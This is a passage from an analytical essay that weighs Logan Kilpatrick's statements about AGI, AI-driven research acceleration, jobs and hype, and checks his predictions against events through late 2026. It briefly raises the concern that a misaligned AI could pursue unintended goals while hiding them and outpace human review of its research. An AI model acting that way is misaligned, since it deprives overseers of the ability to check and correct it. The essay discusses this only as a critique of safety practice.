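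Hassabis gave a more modest account of the present. He saw only "soft self-improvement", with coding agents making engineers more productive. Kilpatrick could accept that, and could even accept that a product release might transform society in the years that followed. A quiet launch is little evidence of what will come after it. Kilpatrick's 2024 post conflated a launch with its later effects when it contrasted a product release with an inflection point in history.

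### Kilpatrick's answer, and OpenAI's figures

Kilpatrick believes in the feedback loop, which he earlier told Sequoia Capital "seems obvious". But in the May 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution, he said it was not realistic in the "short to medium term" for an AI to start large pre-training runs by itself, because they cost too much and a run in the wrong direction takes chips away from human researchers. He expected people to stay "in the driver's seat".

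Tulsee Doshi, who leads product for the Gemini models and joined him in the interview, gave an example of how much the help could already do. She said a colleague in charge of safety and alignment had used her phone while in a hot tub to start a set of experiments that removed or changed parts of Gemini's training data and instructions. The colleague had a report within the hour.

Her story shows the weak point in Kilpatrick's answer. A person was in charge throughout, and the research still went much faster. People could approve every large run while AI designed the experiments, wrote the code and analysed the results. Expensive mistakes also stop being a reason for human control once AI is the better judge of which experiments are worth running, because a company that wanted to avoid wasting a huge run would then let the AI choose. Kilpatrick's point about chips is stronger, because even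 a perfect researcher has to wait for them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives some evidence on both positions. EconoTimes reported the main estimates of how often the company's agents finished research tasks without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

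The trend favours Lifland and colleagues. Success doubled on the shorter tasks in seven months and rose even faster on the longer ones. But Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents still failed to finish more than half the tasks alone, and that OpenAI said "humans are still central to AI development". Agents did best at monitoring training runs, at 79 percent, but watching an expensive run for trouble is far short of deciding whether it should happen.

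Agents that often fail can still save a lot of time. Ten tasks of three hours each would take a researcher 30 hours. If agents finish 46 percent of them, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures, the work takes about 21 hours. The researcher gets through it about 1.4 times as fast, with a person still in charge of everything. Overall progress would speed up by less, because the experiments still need chips.

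Cost has not stopped OpenAI from delegating work either. Udinmwen reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Kilpatrick's limit applies to the very largest runs. The figures are consistent with people still controlling those, but they give little support to the idea that this control keeps research slow. Kilpatrick never said how long the "short to medium term" lasts, but if the AI Futures forecast is right, his answer will be out of date by the end of 2027.

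### Safety, work and human control

Kilpatrick mostly treats a model's bad behaviour as a fault for engineers to fix. In May 2026, Labenz asked about reports that Gemini became discouraged and seemed distressed during long tasks, such as running a café in Sweden. Kilpatrick called such cases a "model bug" and asked users to report them with the thumbs-down button. Doshi added that Google tests each version for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for getting stuck in loops.

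He was also sceptical of interviews in which researchers ask a model how it feels about its work. He said a model has no information about how its company uses it, so it makes up an answer from its training data. That is a fair objection to taking the answers at face value, but it doesn't settle whether a model could have feelings.

User reports work for faults that users can see, but they are much less useful against an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend (misalignment) and hides what it is doing. Kilpatrick did not raise that problem in this interview or with Sequoia Capital. He also did not explain how the people directing an AI would check research that it produced faster than they could read it. Hassabis told Axios that safety work needed to speed up, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to align an automated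 researcher.

Kilpatrick is consistently optimistic about jobs. In 2024 he told The Rundown AI that AI was a tool and that the most successful workers would be those who used it. In 2026 he told Tessl that there would be 100 times as many developers, and that the world could have a million times as much software in ten years. He thought typing code would lose value but understanding problems would remain valuable. He told Sequoia Capital that agents had made him more ambitious and, as far as he could see, had not displaced human developers.

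Kilpatrick also argues from his own work. He told Labenz in 2025 that he wrote about 95 percent of his emails and posts without help from AI, because readers want to hear from a particular person. Labenz replied that he already gave NotebookLM some of the time he used to spend on other people's podcasts. Kilpatrick granted that software was an exception, since few users care who wrote it. The same is surely true of bookkeeping, translation and many other jobs, and his argument does not seem to protect the people who do them. If AGI means a system that can do much of the economically productive work, as he said in 2024, employers will want to use it for that work.

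Kilpatrick is not known to have forecast a date for AGI. In May 2024 he asked Elon Musk, "How long until AGI?", and Musk answered, "Next year". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) quoted the exchange late in 2025. The closest Kilpatrick has come to a forecast is the list he gave Labenz in 2025: somewhat better reasoning, somewhat better use of long inputs, and a memory that works.

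## Whether his statements are forecasts or promotion

Kilpatrick's job is to persuade developers to build on Gemini, so he benefits when Google's technology seems close to AGI. Developers want to build on the models that will lead in a year, and talk of superintelligence attracts attention whether or not it proves correct. These incentives are a good reason to be suspicious of his posts, but he could still be right. His record of predictions and what he admits when the facts are bad for Google are better evidence than his incentives.

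### The charge of hype

Most critics of this kind of posting have written about people other than Kilpatrick. carette.xyz's *The Influentists* complains that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI often post teasers about having achieved AGI internally, and that the models released months later disappoint people. According to a summary, hapticpaper's *The Influentists* (2026), the essay uses the term "influentists" for credible insiders with big audiences who rely on ambiguity and anecdote. The essay opens with a viral post implying that AI had built a complex software system in an hour. Follow-up posts revealed that an expert had already worked out the design and that the result was only a proof of concept.

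"Vagueposting" means hinting at unreleased technology too vaguely for anyone to check, though people also use the word for other vague claims by insiders. The journalist Taylor Lorenz used it in September 2026 about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had warned about the dangers of AI. She said he had given no "actual proof and receipts" of negligence and that such posts would lead to bad policy, Fortune (2026) reported. Coxon was criticising the industry, so vague posting is not always promotion.

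Hints from staff can lead to exaggerated speculation. On 20 January 2025, three weeks after Kilpatrick's "straight shot" post, Altman wrote that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and denied that OpenAI had built AGI. Some fans had concluded that it had from teasers posted by OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025). By August 2026, people were applying numerology to an OpenAI employee's post to guess when the next model would come out, according to Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026).

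Little of the published criticism names Kilpatrick, and most of what does concerns an October 2025 post predicting that everyone would be able to "vibe code" video games, or make them by telling an AI what to write, by the end of that year. The technology account nixCraft replied by quoting a friend who develops games: "Making a game that people want is much, much harder." The newsletter AI For Humans used the post to ask why anyone should vibe code anything. Many other readers treated the post as a teaser for Gemini 3, according to BGR's *Coding Video Games With A Prompt?* (2025), and some thought he had mistyped the year.

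The charge of vagueposting fits the "straight shot" post better. It alluded to what Sutskever "saw," which invited readers to imagine secret evidence. But Kilpatrick soon explained that progress in test-time compute, most of it public, had changed his mind. The post also praised the founder of another company, which would do little to promote Gemini.

### What he posts and how he presents Gemini

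The news site Digg used software to sort 200 of his posts from mid-2026 by topic. Most were about Gemini and developer products, and AGI was not a listed topic. The sample is small and covers only one period, and the software could easily have filed a remark about AGI under Gemini if the post mentioned both. Posts from 2026 also can't show what he was writing about in December 2024. A single post about superintelligence may reach more people than a hundred about the API.

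His interviews tend to fall close to launches. He recorded the May 2026 conversation with Labenz a few days before Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference, where it was launching Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to the episode's introduction. His appearance on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*, which Google AI Studio sponsored, came on the day Google released Gemini 3 Flash. He said on the show that "the intelligence layer that powers the entire internet is basically becoming Flash", a sales line that exaggerates much more than anything in his posts about AGI.

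Kilpatrick often compares Gemini with older versions of Gemini. On the live show he said 3 Flash was better, faster and cheaper than 2.5 Pro. In June 2026 he told Sequoia Capital 3.5 Flash was better at coding than any Pro model Google had ever released. Developers can check such claims, but a company can make them at nearly every launch, even when its rivals are further ahead. He was franker about the competition in his interview around Google I/O in May 2025, when he admitted that he felt pressure not to seem behind.

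AGI is more prominent in the publicity for Release Notes, the company podcast that Kilpatrick hosts. To promote his conversation with Hassabis, Google said, among other things, that a new benchmark in which AI models compete at games would bring the industry closer to AGI. In November 2025 Kilpatrick interviewed Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect. *Be in the know of what's next*, a page on Google's Gemini website, titled the episode "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI", quoting Kavukcuoglu. But the subjects it listed were more ordinary: how people had received Gemini 3, how well it followed instructions and used tools, and how well it worked in different countries.

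Kavukcuoglu admitted that Google had been behind. LongPort's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* reports that he described its recent history as a chase, in what appears to be the same conversation. Google advertised their September 2026 conversation on the same page, this time as a discussion of "frontier models, coding agents, and building AGI". *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, 2026) took the conversation's main message to be that Gemini was moving from answering questions to getting things done for people. In both cases Google used AGI to attract an audience to a conversation about its products.

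### What he admits

Kilpatrick does concede weaknesses. In June 2026, Sonya Huang asked him to grade Google's products as agents on a scale of crawl, walk and run, and he answered "definitely crawl right now". He called her observation that developers seldom chose Gemini for coding "not unreasonable". He also said that Omni, a new model meant to take in and produce every kind of media, was so far only good enough to release for video editing. On the December live show he had said that agents kept disappointing him because they were complicated to set up and broke easily.

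These admissions did Google little harm, because developers who had tried the products already knew. Kilpatrick also paired several of them with a reason for optimism. After the one about coding, he called Google's coding group "the Avengers of AI" and said a laboratory can look "super behind" to outsiders who don't know when it does its large pre-training runs. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it. He wished somebody would track the runs publicly.

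A correction Kilpatrick made in August 2025 is better evidence of good faith. He had announced that Google's paying subscribers could now use the Gemini model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He then wrote, under his own name, that subscribers were getting a faster variation of it and that only a group of mathematicians had the full model. His mistake had made the product sound better than it was. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes both statements.

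Kilpatrick also told Sequoia Capital that it was a "bad trade-off" if talk of building AGI took attention away from what AI could already do. Someone trying to make AGI seem imminent would be unlikely to say this. But he sells the current models, so he also has an interest in drawing attention to them.

### Google's approval of his posts

Sonya Huang asked Kilpatrick whether Google's communications staff had to approve what he wrote. He said, "I don't have to get my tweets approved all the time", so they may approve some of them. He praised the staff, described their job as protecting Google and making sure it told the right story, and said he tried not to lose the trust he had built with them.

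He thinks large companies water down their own stories by passing them through too many people. Others had noticed that Google's communications were vague. A few weeks before the "straight shot" post, Séb Krier joked about how each laboratory communicates, and his version of Google offered "corporate vagueness" about an obscure model available to 14 users. Language Log's *More AI satire* reproduced the joke. An employee who writes like a person is valuable to a company with a reputation for vagueness.

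So the wording of his posts is probably his own, and the "straight shot" post should not be read as Google's official position or as a leaked plan. Writing his own posts does not make him independent, though, because a person who wants to keep his employer's trust will leave some things unsaid without being asked. A post that damaged Google by revealing a problem its customers had not already found would be better evidence of independence, but none of his known concessions does this.

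### How his predictions turned out

Sonya Huang told Kilpatrick that Twitter keeps "a public record of all your predictions", and he joked that he should start deleting his posts automatically. The table lists his main predictions that have a deadline or a reasonably clear test, with results as of early December 2026.

| Date | Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Everyone "able to vibe code video games by the end of 2025" | Can people who don't program make a game worth playing? | Missed, unless very simple games count |
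| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash would "hopefully overtake" 2.5 Flash within a couple of weeks | Number of developers using each | Google holds the figures |
| June 2026 | Anyone with a good idea can make a really fun game: "I want to say this year" | The same, for an original game | Due at the end of December; doubtful in August |
| June 2026 | Businesses will feel the effect of agents outside coding "this year" | No agreed measure | Due at the end of December |
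| June 2026 | Mathematics, finance and science are candidates for superhuman AI after coding | Results beyond any person's | Proofs of October and November 2026 support mathematics; the others are unsettled |
| June 2026 | Building a custom agent harness gives no edge in 12 months | Do developers still gain by building one? | Due in June 2027 |

The video-game prediction is the clearest, and Kilpatrick effectively conceded that it had failed. In June 2026, more than five months after the deadline, Sonya Huang asked him whether it had come true, and he said "It feels close". He explained that he had based it on early data from AI Studio, where about 20 percent of the apps people were making were games. People were therefore already making games of some kind when he posted, so he was predicting something new only if he meant games fun enough to play again, and in that case he was too early.

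The post was also well timed for Google, which introduced vibe coding in AI Studio that weekend. Google presented the tools as a way to help people who had "never written a line of code". Support for multiplayer games and saved progress followed in March 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *Google AI Studio now lets you vibe code AI native apps*. So the post was both a forecast and an advertisement for a product he was launching.

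His newer forecast is doing somewhat better. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported that by August 2026 people were posting playable shooters, snowboarding games and dungeon games made by prompting, but that current models could really only remake existing games. Making something that looked original took many expensive rounds of prompting. Many of the creators said they had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or the Chinese model DeepSeek, so Kilpatrick could turn out to be right about the technology without Google getting the credit.

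Events since June support his choice of mathematics. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified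 it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Kilpatrick deserves some credit for this prediction, but mathematics was a safe choice because he gave no date and, as he mentioned in the same answer, AI-generated proofs were already in the news. He was most interested in science, partly because early benefits would help the public see what AI could do for them, so his list mixed what he expected with what he wanted. But he did not say that Google would lead in these fields, and the proofs came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the prediction did little to promote Gemini.

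The forecast about agent harnesses serves Google's interests more directly. If developers stop gaining from their own harnesses, they will depend more on the companies that supply the models, and Google was promoting Antigravity at the time. An early piece of evidence, from a test of exploring unfamiliar environments called ARC-AGI-3, can be read either way. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness that treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9 percent with an adapter that kept OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning between requests.

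The gap shows that the software around a model still matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence against Kilpatrick than it seems. The better score came from using a feature that OpenAI supplies, and he expects model makers to provide what developers used to build. The test in June 2027 should be whether developers can still beat the makers' own harnesses on ordinary work.

### The claims that could not fail

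The predictions about games and harnesses could be proven wrong because they have deadlines. The "straight shot" claim had no deadline, and no result could have refuted it. His claim that jagged superintelligence will come before AGI could be proven wrong, but only if people agreed on when AGI had arrived.

Kilpatrick's December 2024 prediction that AGI will look like a product release is a more interesting case, because some people think it has already come true. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Brockman said "I do think we're there" about AGI, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said it had arrived. If they are right, AGI came much as Kilpatrick predicted. But AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. A company can make the prediction come true by calling its new model AGI at launch.

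Other guests on the December 2025 live show were more specific. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 60 to 70 percent. No single event short of catastrophe would prove him wrong either, but listeners know roughly what he believes and can tell when he changes his mind. The hosts did not ask Kilpatrick for an AGI forecast, and he did not offer one. He could make his claim testable by predicting, for example, that two companies will sell systems that can do most office jobs before 2029, and that the second will launch within six months of the first.
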